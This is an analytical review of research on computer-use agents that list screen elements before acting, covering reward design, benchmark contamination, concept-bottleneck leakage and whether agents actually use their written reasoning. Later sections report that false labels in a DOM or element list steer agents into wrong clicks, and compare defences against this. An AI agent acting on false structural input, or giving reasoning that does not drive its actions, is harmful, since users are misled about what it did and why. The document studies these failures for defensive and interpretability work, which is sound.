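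3. GPT-4o picked the elements that help carry out the instruction, described each in a sentence, and wrote up to five sentences of reasoning that lead to the action.
4. People removed samples with wrong instructions, answers or key elements.

The result, UI Comprehension-Bench, has 3,471 training samples and 22,736 test samples. Of its 1,576,068 elements, 57,332 are key elements, or about two per screen.

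GPT-4o's prompt included the correct type of action, the target area and any text to enter, so the key elements it listed justify an action it had already been given. In one sample, the user wants a reminder for 10 November, and the correct click is at (719, 1236). The first key element is the date "10" at (721, 1239), less than four pixels away, described as "the target date for setting the reminder".

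Another sample has a less obvious problem. The user wants to see Leonardo's Mona Lisa in the art app Artsy, and the correct action is to open Artsy. GPT-4o listed five pieces of text about the Mona Lisa from the current screen, including one about a version by a different painter. An agent needs none of them to open the app, yet GPT-4o's reasoning includes some of them as relevant. A model that imitates such labels learns to name plausible elements even when the action doesn't depend on them.

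As evidence of quality, Li and colleagues report that the reasoning covers more than 90% of the key elements' text for most action types. But GPT-4o wrote the elements and the reasoning in the same response, so a large overlap is unsurprising.

### How the reward works

Each entry in UILoop's list gives an element's position and a sentence on its meaning and function. The agent learned to write these lists through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's responses and training makes the better ones more likely. The score has four parts:

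- **format** is 1 if the response has the required structure of list, reasoning and action, and 0 otherwise.
- **loc** measures how close the listed positions are to those of the key elements.
- **lin** measures how similar the descriptions are to GPT-4o's.
- **lev** is 1 if the action is correct, including its position or text where the action needs one, and 0 otherwise.

For each key element, the program finds the nearest listed element and calculates

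1 − distance / screen diagonal

and loc is the average over the key elements. The total reward is

r = format + 4 × loc × lin + 5 × [loc × lin > 0.5] × lev

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The model therefore earns nothing for a correct action unless its list is good enough.

Suppose a response has the right format and the right action, with loc = 0.9. If lin = 0.6, the product is 0.54 and the reward is 1 + 2.16 + 5 = 8.16. If lin = 0.5, the product is 0.45 and the reward is 1 + 1.8 + 0 = 2.8. A slightly different description lowers the reward by more than five points, even though the click is the same.

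Training compares five responses to the same screen and gives each an advantage:

advantage = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r

If one response earns 8.16 and the other four earn 2.8, the average is 3.87. The best response gets an advantage of about 2 and the others about −0.5, so training makes those four less likely even though they all contain the correct action. Li and colleagues intended this order, with the model learning to recognise elements first and to use them second.

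The reward only loosely tests whether a list is accurate. A phone screen of 1080 by 2400 pixels has a diagonal of 2,632 pixels, so a position 263 pixels off still scores 0.9. The formula also doesn't penalize extra entries, and a longer list can only raise loc. An accurate description can lose points just because GPT-4o worded it differently.

The reward does not check whether the click falls on a listed element. It compares the list with one set of labels and the action with another, so a model could score well on both without using the list to choose the action.

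### Accuracy on phones and in professional software

The closest comparison is with GUI-R1. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-R1*, started from the same Qwen2.5-VL models, used the same kind of reinforcement learning, and trained on a similar number of examples, about 3,000. Their agent writes its reasoning and then its action, without an element list. The first column of results gives the share of steps that each agent got entirely right on AndroidControl's "High" setting. The others give click accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, first as Li and colleagues report it and then as the plain average of their twelve category scores:

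| Agent | AndroidControl-High | ScreenSpot-Pro, reported | ScreenSpot-Pro, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-R1-3B | 46.6% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| UILoop-3B | 70.5% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| GUI-R1-7B | 51.7% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| UILoop-7B | 76.3% | 31.8% | 28.4% |

UILoop leads by about 24 points on the phone steps. On ScreenSpot-Pro, its reported lead of two to three points over GUI-R1 seems to come from how the scores were averaged. GUI-R1's totals are plain averages of the twelve categories, unlike UILoop's. When plain averages are used for both, the small models tie and UILoop-7B falls slightly behind. Weighting each category by its number of instructions might still favour UILoop, but any benefit for plain pointing is small.

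The difference between the two benchmarks is plausible because listing candidates could help an agent more with choosing the next step, which AndroidControl-High requires, than with locating a given target.

### How much of the lead comes from naming elements?

UILoop's training samples include some from AndroidControl's training set. Luo and colleagues do not name AndroidControl among their sources, so UILoop may have had more practice with this benchmark's tasks and labelling habits. Such practice can help a lot. In *GUI-JEPA*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 4,000 AndroidControl tasks to return a short action directly, and it got 70.9% of steps right. Their model also received elements from the accessibility tree, trained for far more steps and was tested on only part of the test set, so the figure isn't directly comparable with UILoop's. It still shows that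 a model can come fairly close to 76.3% without writing a list of elements.

Li and colleagues also leave strong direct agents out of their comparison. The same GUI-JEPA paper lists published scores of 74.4% for UI-TARS-7B and 75.2% for UI-Venus-Navi-7B, both of which work from screenshots. *PrecogUI* (2026) reports 76.4% for an agent that simulates the results of its actions and retrieves past experience. UILoop is therefore among the best agents of its size on this benchmark, but not far ahead of the others.

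The scores of the weaker baselines vary widely between papers. Li and colleagues claim that UILoop leads OS-Atlas-Pro-7B by 58 points, but that model scores only 18.3% in their tests. *BTL-UI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on another agent that lists elements first, gives the same model 71.2%. *OS-ATLAS* (2024) reports the same score after fine-tuning on agent tasks. UILoop's lead over that score is 5 points.

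The UILoop paper reports two scores for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on what is supposed to be the same benchmark, 47.1% in one table and 53.6% in another. The GUI-JEPA paper lists it at 62.9%. The gain from training could therefore be 29, 23 or 13 points, depending on which baseline is right.

Differences in scoring and labels explain some of this variation. *AndroidControl-Curated* (2025) reports that the same model, GUI-R1-7B, scored 46.3% on the original benchmark and 57.5% on a version with corrected labels and scoring.

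### Did UILoop train on its test questions?

Li and colleagues report that the training samples come from the training sets of six datasets, including ScreenSpot and ScreenSpot-Pro. This is puzzling because researchers built both for testing. *SeeClick* (2024) introduced ScreenSpot as an evaluation benchmark, with new samples that existing training data did not contain. *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025) describes ScreenSpot-Pro as a test of how well models generalise to real professional software.

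Li and colleagues write that the training and test parts of their own benchmark are separate, but the model could still have trained on some of the ScreenSpot-Pro items it was later tested on. Outsiders could not check this at first, because in May 2026 the project's page, zjukg's *UILoop*, offered the code but listed the benchmark as still "being finalized". Any overlap brought little visible advantage, since UILoop's results on ScreenSpot-Pro barely differ from GUI-R1's. Repeated questions are less of a concern for the phone results, because AndroidControl does have an official training set.

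### What the ablations add

Li and colleagues also trained versions of UILoop with parts of the reward missing, which is a fairer test than comparing it with other teams' agents. Adding the location reward to the reward for correct actions raised click accuracy by 7.9 points for the small model and 8.6 for the large one. Adding the description reward then raised the share of correct steps by 11.1 and 13.7 points. If the versions otherwise had the same training, rewarding good lists of elements made the agent more accurate.

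The reason for the gain is less clear. UILoop may choose better actions because it has just written a useful list. But the rewards could also have taught it to choose better actions even if it doesn't use the list. The key element is often the one to click, so the location reward gives partial credit for a near miss, while the action reward gives none. GPT-4o also had the correct action when it wrote the descriptions, so a model that learns to match them learns something about that action. Li and colleagues could have tested whether the list matters by having the trained agent act without writing one and measuring how much accuracy it lost.

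### Correct and false descriptions

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues gave element descriptions to five models without UILoop training. Each model worked through AndroidControl-High three times, once with no descriptions, once with correct ones and once with false ones. These are the shares of steps it got right:

| Model | No descriptions | Correct descriptions | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
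| GPT-4o-mini | 20.9% | 51.4% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.7% | 48.3% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.6% | 72.3% | 49.6% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 37.5% | 53.8% | 35.8% |
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B | 18.3% | 45.1% | 16.7% |

Li and colleagues measure the effect as the average change in three scores: correct type of action, correct click position, and correct step overall. Correct descriptions raised the average by 12.8 to 29.4 points, while false ones lowered it by 1.4 to 6.2. They conclude that understanding elements is critical to choosing actions.

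The gains are weak evidence for that conclusion because the correct descriptions may reveal the correct action. The descriptions are probably the benchmark's own labels, in which case GPT-4o chose them after seeing that action. In the reminder example, a model could copy the first position on the list and be right without looking at the calendar. GPT-4o-mini's results suggest that such copying happened. Its click accuracy rose from 6.9% to 62.9%, and a model that started so low is unlikely to have learned to locate elements from a few sentences. A better test would have GPT-4o choose the key elements without knowing the action. If the gains persisted, they would have to come from the descriptions themselves.

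The small losses are also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues write that false descriptions "significantly increase task failure rates", but for Qwen2.5-VL-7B the failure rate rose only from 46.4% to 50.4%. OS-Atlas-Pro-7B had the largest average loss, but most of the drop was in how often it chose the right type of action, and its share of correct steps fell by just 1.6 points. Weak models had few correct steps to lose, and the paper does not explain how the researchers made the false descriptions, some of which may have been too obviously wrong to mislead a model. The models also had the screenshot, so they may have detected the contradiction or relied little on the text.

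The same experiment suggests that UILoop's training taught more than recognising elements. When given correct element descriptions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B got 48.3% of steps right. After UILoop training, it got 70.5% right even though it had to find the elements itself. Part of this 22-point difference probably comes from learning which actions the benchmark expects, such as opening an app directly instead of looking for its icon.

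### What does a comprehension score of 26.1 mean?

Li and colleagues use their new benchmark to measure how well agents understand elements. The three scores follow the same formulas as the rewards, and the overall score is their product:

| Model | Overall | Locate | Describe | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UILoop-7B | 26.1 | 86.4 | 49.3 | 61.3 |
| UILoop-3B | 18.0 | 80.3 | 44.7 | 50.2 |
| GUI-R1-7B | 10.5 | 62.6 | 47.6 | 35.3 |
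| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.7 | 46.8 | 27.5 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 22.5 | 30.7 | 11.8 |

UILoop-7B's total of 0.261 is the product of three average scores (0.864 × 0.493 × 0.613), not the share of screens it understood. Multiplying the averages exaggerates differences, and an agent that scored 0.8 on every part would total only 0.51.

Under the published formula, a program that always listed the centre of the screen would get a location score of at least 50, because no point on a screen is farther from the centre than half the diagonal. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored lower than that, so pointing at the wrong place can't be the only reason for their low scores. They probably often failed to produce a list in the required format, or gave positions on a different scale. Li and colleagues cite these results as evidence that existing models don't understand interfaces, but the models may have scored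 low partly because they had never been trained on the format.

If every screen were a 1080 by 2400 phone screen, UILoop-7B's 86.4 would correspond to an average error of 358 pixels. That is more than the 277 pixels between the label of a medium pizza and the "ADD" button below it in the paper's example of a pizza-ordering app. An agent could swap the positions of the label and the button and still score almost 0.9 for each.

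UILoop's smallest improvement over GUI-R1-7B was in its descriptions, which scored only 1.7 points higher even though UILoop's reward depended on them. The description score measures similarity to GPT-4o's text, so it can't show whether UILoop's descriptions are true. GPT-4o itself scored only 30.7 when it described the elements without the parser's marks and the correct action, so its reference descriptions evidently depend a good deal on that extra information.

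### BTL-UI: a shorter list

Zhang and colleagues built BTL-UI on the same Qwen2.5-VL models. BTL stands for Blink-Think-Link, the three parts of the model's output: a list of up to five relevant elements, the reasoning, and the command. They compare these parts to a person's quick eye movements, thought and hand movement.

Each list entry contains a number, a box and the word "dynamic" if the element responds to the user or "static" if it doesn't. In the earlier toolbar example, "Save As" might appear as element 1, with the box (170, 40, 250, 70) and the word "dynamic". A reader would need the screenshot to know that this is "Save As". UILoop's sentences are easier to read, but BTL-UI's boxes show an element's full extent, so a program can easily check whether the click falls inside one. The list can be empty, for example when the agent has to scroll to find what it needs.

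Zhang and colleagues made their labels much as Li and colleagues did, using a parser to find elements and a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, to pick and rank the relevant ones. They report that this model used the instruction and the history but not the correct action. If so, its labels are less likely than GPT-4o's to leak the answer.

The reward has three parts, each worth at most 1:

r = format + list + action

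The list part of BTL-UI's reward depends only on the best match between a listed box and a labelled one, so one good box can earn the full list score even if the other four are useless. The action part is 1 only if the whole action is correct. A correct click after a useless list therefore earns 2 points out of 3, while in UILoop a correct click after a list that misses the threshold earns at most 3 out of 10. BTL-UI's training gives the agent much less incentive than UILoop's to write a good list before it acts.

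Its experiments give a clearer estimate of what the list contributes. On AndroidControl-High, these are the shares of correct steps for the seven-billion-parameter model:

| Training method | Without element lists | With element lists |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating correct responses | 60.6% | 65.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 65.4% | 69.2% |

The gains are 5.0 and 3.8 points, far less than the 24.6 points between UILoop-7B and GUI-R1-7B. Either kind of training without lists had already raised the model from 47.1% to more than 60%. The training set had only 4,000 samples, 1,000 of them from AndroidControl. About four or five points is a more believable estimate of what an explicit element step adds to a small model than the 24.6-point gap, because those two agents had different training data. The estimate is still uncertain, since Zhang and colleagues appear to have trained each version only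 once, and the second comparison changes the reward as well as the data.

Listing more elements raised accuracy from 66.6% with one element to 69.2% with five. A sixth brought no further gain and lowered click accuracy from 76.9% to 73.1%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the lists usually make the output longer and add computation.

BTL-UI also improved at plain pointing, from 87.1% to 89.1% on ScreenSpot-v2 and from 29.0% to 33.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro. UI-TARS-7B scored higher on both (91.6% and 35.7%) without listing elements. The gap was much larger on GUI-Odyssey, a set of phone tasks that often span several apps, where UI-TARS-7B scored 87.0% and BTL-UI-7B scored 65.4%. Zhang and colleagues point out that UI-TARS trained on 50 billion tokens, so element lists may partly make up for a lack of training data.

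Zhang and colleagues call their results "conclusive empirical validation" of the framework. The results support the claim that the lists improve accuracy, but the likeness to human perception remains an analogy because they did not compare BTL-UI's lists with people's eye movements.

### Are the agents easier to interpret?

Li and colleagues make the stronger claim that UILoop shows "superior interpretability". Their main evidence is the pizza example, in which the user wants a 10-inch medium pizza with a thin crust. UILoop lists the "Medium 10" option and the "ADD" button, writes that it will add this pizza, and clicks the exact location it listed for the button. A direct agent instead clicks a picture of a seven-inch pizza. A reader can follow UILoop's steps easily, and can also see that neither listed element concerns the crust.

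The example shows that the record can be readable and match the action. But Li and colleagues chose the example themselves, and it compares an agent that succeeded with one that failed. A fairer comparison would use cases where both agents failed, since developers most need an explanation when an agent fails. Li and colleagues also did not run a user study in which people tried to predict UILoop's actions or find its mistakes.

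Li and colleagues went through 100 AndroidControl-High samples by hand and found that UILoop made one error in locating elements, eight in describing them, and 31 in using them. Most of the errors were therefore in the choice of action rather than in the list. A reviewer who checked only whether the listed elements were on the screen would miss these 31. An accuracy of 76.3% would predict only about 24 failed steps, fewer than the 40 errors counted, so some steps may have had more than one error.

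An example from BTL-UI shows how a list of elements can help a reader interpret an apparent mistake. The task was to listen to the radio station Radio GupShup 94.3 FM, but the search box showed "93.5 FM" because of an error in the recorded steps. The benchmark's next action is to click the search icon. BTL-UI listed that icon but clicked "94.3 FM" in the search history instead. Because the icon is on the list, a reader has good reason to think the agent detected it and preferred another option. If the agent had output only a click coordinate, the reader couldn't tell whether it had missed the icon.

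Even so, the list may not have influenced BTL-UI's choice, since the model still had the screenshot. Neither paper reports a test that changed only the agent's own list. Li and colleagues came closest by giving models false descriptions, but those models had not learned to write lists.

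## Does the action depend on the elements the agent is shown or names?

An element list explains a click only if a different list could have led to a different click. Whether it could depends on how information gets from the screen to the click:

| Arrangement | What the action can depend on | Effect of editing the list |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | The list, the instruction and the history | The action changes if it relied on the edited entry |
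| Accompanying record | The screen, the instruction and the history | None |
| Both routes open | All of these | Unknown without a test |

An agent given an accessibility tree without a screenshot can only learn what is on the screen through the tree. Gemini's "intent" sentence can't have influenced the click if it comes after the coordinates. UILoop and BTL-UI keep the screenshot, so they can choose where to click using the element list or directly from the image, and their output alone can't show whether the list influenced the click.

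### Changing one entry

A researcher can find out by editing the list:

1. Save the screenshot, the instruction and the list that the agent wrote.
2. Change one entry and work out which action the new list implies.
3. Put the edited list in place of the original and let the agent continue, with the same screenshot.
4. Check whether the action changed as predicted.

In the toolbar example, a correct list gives "Save As" the box (170, 40, 250, 70), and the agent clicks (210, 55). The researcher could move the listed box 200 pixels to the right. If the click moves to (410, 55), the agent took the position from its list; if it stays at (210, 55), the position probably came from the screenshot. To test the labels instead, the researcher could swap the names "Save" and "Save As" in the list and tell the agent to click "Save As". An agent that relies on the listed names would then click (130, 55),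 the centre of the real Save button.

The prediction in step 2 matters because an agent that clicks at random after an edit has reacted to the list without using it as a reader would expect. It also helps to include a control edit, such as renaming an unrelated Print button in the list, which should not change where the agent clicks.

The test is less conclusive when the agent ignores the edit. An edited list contradicts the screenshot, so an agent might disregard it but still rely on its lists when they are correct.

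### Concept bottleneck models

Image classifiers raised the same problem before computer-use agents did. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained models that first predict features a person would recognise and then predict the answer from those features alone. For knee x-rays, the model predicted ten clinical features, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and used them to grade the severity of arthritis. For bird photographs, it predicted 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and used them to pick one of 200 species. In symbols,

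answer = f(g(image))

where g produces the features and f never receives the image. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can correct that value, and f calculates a new grade. In a simulation of such corrections, fixing two features reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3.

The bottleneck slightly improved accuracy on the x-rays but reduced it on the birds. An ordinary classifier got the bird species wrong 17.5% of the time, compared with 19.9% for a bottleneck model whose two stages were trained together and about 24% for models whose stages were trained separately. The most accurate bird classifier, with an error rate of 16.2%, predicted the attributes as a side task and did not use them to choose the species, so editing them could not change its answer.

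Koh and colleagues also considered adding a direct connection from the image to the answer, for cases where the chosen features leave something out. They warned that this would make it impossible to test a single feature cleanly, because the connection might carry the same information. An agent that lists elements but still receives the screenshot has this kind of connection.

### How a bottleneck leaks

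Extra information can get past a model's bottleneck even without a direct connection. Most of these classifiers pass on a probability for each feature instead of a yes or no, and the exact value can carry extra information. Researchers call this leakage.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) and *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) both discuss the task of classifying handwritten digits as odd or even, where the bottleneck might contain only two features, "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?". Both correct answers are no for a 7 and for an 8, so they don't distinguish the two digits. But the first stage might output probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 for a typical 7 and 0.01 and 0.03 for a typical 8, and the second stage can learn to use these differences to tell the digits apart. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*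 reports that such probabilities carried much more information than the features themselves, even when the first stage had finished training before anyone chose a task.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* offers a way to measure this. The 2025 paper defines leakage as

leakage = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy possible from the true features, 0)

If the true features allow at most 80% accuracy and the model reaches 88%, the leakage is 8 points. Leakage also makes corrections unreliable, since replacing a predicted value with the true one deletes the extra information. Koh and colleagues had seen a similar effect in one of their x-ray models, which was trained with little weight on getting the features right. It became slightly less accurate when they replaced its predicted features with the correct ones.

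Getting the features right doesn't prevent leakage either. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that these models contain information from outside their named features, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that a predicted feature can reveal more about the answer than the true feature does. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists several remedies, including passing on only a yes or no for each feature. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) uses edits to the feature values as a check, because a model that bypasses its features should improve less when given correct values and worsen less when given false ones. The paper found that pattern, but cautions that a weak response to edits does not measure leakage directly.

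A written element list contains no probabilities that could carry extra information, but it can still leak information in other ways, such as through the order of its entries. Suppose an agent always puts the element it will click at the top of the list, and a second model, which has no screenshot, learns to click the top entry. The list is then a strict bottleneck, but the descriptions in it don't affect the choice. Someone who read "Save As, a button that saves a copy" would mistake the description for the reason for the click. Shuffling the entries would expose this, because the second model would still click the top entry, whatever its label.

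### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

In at least one case, an explicit object layer revealed that an agent was choosing correct actions for the wrong reason. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents for nine Atari video games. Each agent starts from a list of on-screen objects and their properties, such as position, size and colour. Fixed functions calculate relations between the objects, such as distance, and a decision tree picks the action. In a skiing game, for example, one rule steers right when the horizontal distance to the left flag exceeds 15 pixels. The agents scored about as well as ordinary neural networks, or better, on all nine games, in some cases with extra guidance from the researchers.

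In Pong, a player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The tree showed that the agent compared the height of its own paddle with the height of its opponent's and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of the ball and that paddle have a correlation above 0.99. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, the agent fell to the level of random play. Ordinary neural-network agents did too, even though importance maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like a sensible basis for playing.

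The bottleneck also made the fault easy to fix. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects, and the new agent could play whether or not the opponent was visible. If an agent has another view of the screen, deleting an object from the list doesn't guarantee that the agent will ignore it.

The decision tree's readable rule, which used the object list, showed which object mattered, and the test with an invisible opponent confirmed it. The list alone would not have revealed the problem, because it included the ball and both paddles, as did the importance maps. A computer-use agent has a large language model instead of a decision tree. Researchers can edit its element list, but they still cannot see how the model chooses an action from it.

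The games were also an easy setting because the object list came from the game's memory and was almost perfect. When the researchers simulated a poorer detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, agents with a neural network instead of the tree learned about as well in all but one game. But software screens contain far more kinds of objects, and the parsers that read them make more varied mistakes.

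### When models ignore what they have just written

Language models often produce an intermediate structure and then fail to use it. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran the editing test on twelve models and four text tasks. In one task, the model marks a chemistry answer by filling in a list of true-or-false items, each worth some points, and then gives a total. In another, it traces a short program line by line and then states the output. The other two involve checking claims. A fixed rule C turns the structure into the answer, so every edit has one correct result. The researchers compared two scores:

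consistent = share of cases where C(m) = y

consistent and responsive = share of cases where C(m) = y and C(m\*) = y\*

m is the model's own structure and y is its answer. m\* is the edited structure and y\* is the answer the model gives after the edit. The second score was lower by an average of 18 to 24 percentage points on three tasks and by 7 on the fourth.

Models relied less on the structure when they had an easier way to get the answer. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave an output that matched its own program trace 74% of the time, but it followed an edited trace only 17% of the time. It still had the program, so it could work out the output directly. On the chemistry task, where models did poorly when they graded answers directly, the same model followed 83% of the edits. If computer-use agents behave similarly, their element lists will affect their actions most on screens that are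 hard for them to read, and a very capable agent might produce excellent lists but hardly use them.

Having an external program calculate the answer from the model's structure worked much better than telling the model to follow that structure. When Somov and colleagues did this with eight models, the gap between the two scores fell below 3 points in most cases. Stronger instructions helped on some tasks and did harm on others. A harness that clicks the centre of whichever numbered box the model picks similarly takes the choice of click position away from the model.

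Training Qwen3-8B to prefer answers that followed edited structures raised its fact-checking accuracy from 63% to 92%, and the share of its answers that matched its own structures from 72% to 93%. But the score that also required it to follow edits went from 31% to 29%. A model can therefore become more accurate and more consistent with its own structures without relying on them more, so UILoop's higher accuracy doesn't show whether it uses its lists.

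Images that a model selects for itself can matter even less. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied two models that zoom in on part of a picture before answering a question about it. Replacing the enlarged region with a different part of the same picture lowered accuracy by only 1.0 and 1.6 points on V\* Bench, a test of small details in large images. Inserting mistakes into the models' written reasoning lowered it by 13.1 and 8.2 points, though part of that larger drop may occur because a mistake in the text can give the model a wrong answer to copy.

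Liu and colleagues blame the training, which rewarded the models for zooming in whether or not the region was useful. They trained another model with a reward for choosing regions that were small but sufficient to answer the question. Showing this model the wrong region lowered its score by 3.7 points, a larger but still modest effect. Some computer-use agents can also zoom, but a log entry showing that an agent enlarged the Save button is weak evidence that the enlarged view affected its click.

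### A screenshot and a DOM that disagree

The closest test on real interfaces is in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, which examines agents that receive both a screenshot and a structured description such as a DOM. The researchers changed one value in the description, left the screenshot alone, and asked the model what the interface showed. In one example, a control is labelled "Reservations" in the screenshot but "Budget Truck" in the edited DOM, so the model has to choose between them. Because the edit implies a particular wrong answer, this is the one-entry test applied to elements the agent receives rather than elements it writes.

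The benchmark has 735 such questions, or probes. For 230 of them, the researchers edited the structure for text on web pages (120), icons and other controls on phones (50), and icons and labels in desktop programs (60). In 225 probes, taken from live websites, the DOM and the screen already disagreed. Another 250 concern phone elements that the structure lists but the screen may not show, and the remaining 30 are control probes with visible phone elements.

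A wrong answer could mean that the model can't read the screen, so the researchers also asked each question with the screenshot alone. Their main measure, the Perception-Fusion Gap, counts only the probes that the model passed in that condition:

gap = (probes answered correctly from the screenshot alone, but with the false value once the model also has the edited structure) / (probes answered correctly from the screenshot alone)

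These are the results for text on web pages:

| Model | Correct with screenshot alone | False value chosen with both | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 89% | 79% | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 85% | 77% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 72% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 90% | 61% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 55% | 0.51 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 92% | 51% | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 41% | 0.30 |

InternVL3-8B, for example, read about 107 of the 120 labels correctly from the screenshot and then gave the false DOM value for about 80 of them. A model might have guessed some labels from the rest of the page, so the researchers repeated the check on the four open models with a tight crop around the element. The gap changed by six points at most.

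In a sample of 120 probes, two people given both the screenshot and the structure chose the false value 3% of the time. But they were asked to pick the value on the screen, while the models got a neutral prompt. With a prompt stating that the screenshot was authoritative, GPT-5.4's gap fell from 0.51 to 0.05. Much of its original gap may therefore reflect uncertainty about which source to follow.

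The models did not always rely on the structure. In a separate test of two models, the researchers made the element unreadable by blurring it. Accuracy fell almost to chance with the image alone, but rose to 95% and 100% when the models also had a correct description. On the phone probes, which asked about a control's type (such as whether it was an icon) rather than its text, five of the seven models followed the screenshot at least 80% of the time. The exceptions were GPT-5.4-nano and OS-Atlas. The researchers suggest that OS-Atlas learned to rely on structure because it was trained to act on lists of elements, which is plausible but rests on one model.

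### Outdated structure on live pages

The edited labels might be unlike those an agent would encounter in practice. To check this, the researchers searched 38 live websites for naturally occurring disagreements. Annotators confirmed what the screen showed in 182 of the 225 cases.

The type of disagreement made a large difference. Some elements had a hidden label or title worded differently from the visible text, and the four open models followed the hidden wording on at most 8% of probes. Other elements, such as clocks, counters and price tickers, had changed between the capture of the DOM and the screenshot, and the models gave the outdated value on 38% to 88% of probes. This result rests on 42 probes from 11 websites. The researchers waited for a fixed time between the two captures, so the result shows how models respond to an outdated DOM but not how often agents receive one.

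Phone elements that existed only in the structure had a similar effect. Two people confirmed that 114 of the 250 candidates were absent from the screen, but three models still reported them as visible on 75% to 99% of probes. Qwen3-VL-30B did so on only 19%, even though it was among the models most often misled by outdated web text. Resistance to one kind of false structure is therefore a poor predictor of resistance to another.

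### Was it really that one value?

The false label is one of many lines of structure that might have influenced the answer. To isolate its effect, the researchers took cases in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B had followed the structure and blanked out the model's internal input for the false value alone. In the web-text cases, this switched the answer to the one on the screen 63% of the time, compared with 3% when they blanked out the same number of random structure tokens. The corresponding figures were 56% and 5% for OS-Atlas, and 30% and 8% for InternVL3-8B.

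This is strong evidence that the copied value caused many of the wrong answers on web pages. But in the desktop probes, removing the value switched only 5% of answers, about the same as removing random tokens. The structure's influence there was probably spread over more of the text.

The gradient evidence is much weaker. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, image tokens had an average gradient score of 0.028 when the answer followed the structure and 0.034 when it followed the screen. Because the scores were above zero on every probe, the researchers conclude that the model processed the visual evidence and then overrode it. But a score above zero shows only that some part of the page image had an influence, not necessarily the label. The test with cropped images is better evidence that the model could read the label.

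### From a wrong answer to a wrong click

A model that misreports a label might still click the right element. The researchers tested this in AndroidWorld and in MiniWoB++, a collection of short web tasks in a real browser. They swapped two labels in the element list, left the screenshot and all positions correct, and asked the model to click the element with one of those labels. Three open models, which had to answer with an element's number in the list, chose the element falsely listed under the requested label on 80% to 100% of probes. Without the swap, they made errors on at most 5%.

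Part of this comes from the model having to answer with a number. In the comparison of answer formats mentioned earlier, one model rarely followed the structure when it gave coordinates, but did so on 64% of probes with element identifiers and 90% with list numbers. Coordinates were also unreliable, because with them the model missed 43% of targets even when the structure contained nothing false. It also clicked on 84% of the elements that researchers had added to the structure but were not on the screen.

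A false label at the start of a task often caused the whole task to fail. The researchers ran 62 MiniWoB++ episodes per model and swapped labels only at the first step. Success rates fell from 77–86% to 21–29%. On tasks that needed two or more steps, models that followed the false label at the first step failed at least 97% of the time. These figures probably overstate the danger for everyday tasks, because almost half of the episodes involved clicking buttons in a set order, where one wrong click may be impossible to undo.

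### Can a second look at the screen help?

The researchers compared three defences on four open models. One is an instruction to give priority to the screenshot. Another crops the chosen element out of the screenshot, asks whether it shows the requested label, and refuses to click if it doesn't. The last makes the same check but then searches the other elements for one that does show the label. These are the results on MiniWoB++ with swapped labels, where a refusal counts as an error:

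| Defence | Errors | Clicks on the falsely labelled element | Extra model calls per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96–100% | 93–98% | 0 |
| Instruction | 95–100% | 92–97% | 0 |
| Check and refuse | 96–100% | 22–38% | 1 |
| Check and search | 56–75% | 28–43% | about 2 |

The instruction that had worked well on GPT-5.4's answers barely helped with these clicks. The researchers attribute this to the numbered list, which forces the model back to the false labels. But the two tests also used different models, so weaker instruction-following could be part of the reason.

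Refusing prevents most of the harmful clicks, which may be worthwhile before a payment or a deletion, but it does not complete the task. On the denser AndroidWorld screens, it also raised the error rate to as much as 48% when the labels were correct. Searching for the right element was the only defence that reduced both kinds of failure, but models using it still failed on more than half of the probes, with error rates of 68% to 94% on AndroidWorld.

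### Do models know which source they used?

Each model also had to say whether its answer came from the screenshot, the structure or both, or that it was unsure. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* reports that its frontier model never named the screenshot as the source when its answer had followed the structure. If this held more widely, an agent's log could include a useful warning about where each value came from.

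The result is encouraging, but a model that always answered "both" would also have a perfect record on this measure. The paper does not report how often the model named the structure when it had followed the screen, so the comparison is incomplete.

GPT-5.4's stated value did help predict its clicks. In a separate task with 120 false labels, it clicked the wrong element 65% of the time when it had reported the false value and 26% of the time when it had reported the visible one. This doesn't show that the stated value caused the click, since a small or unclear label could lead the model both to report the false value and to click the wrong element.

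### Influential and wrong

A faithful record of an agent's action should contain the interface structure that determined it, but that structure can be wrong about the screen. For example, an agent might sell shares because the DOM gives a price of 104 when the screen has already changed to 97. A log of the DOM would correctly explain the sale, but it would mislead anyone who used it to learn what the screen showed.

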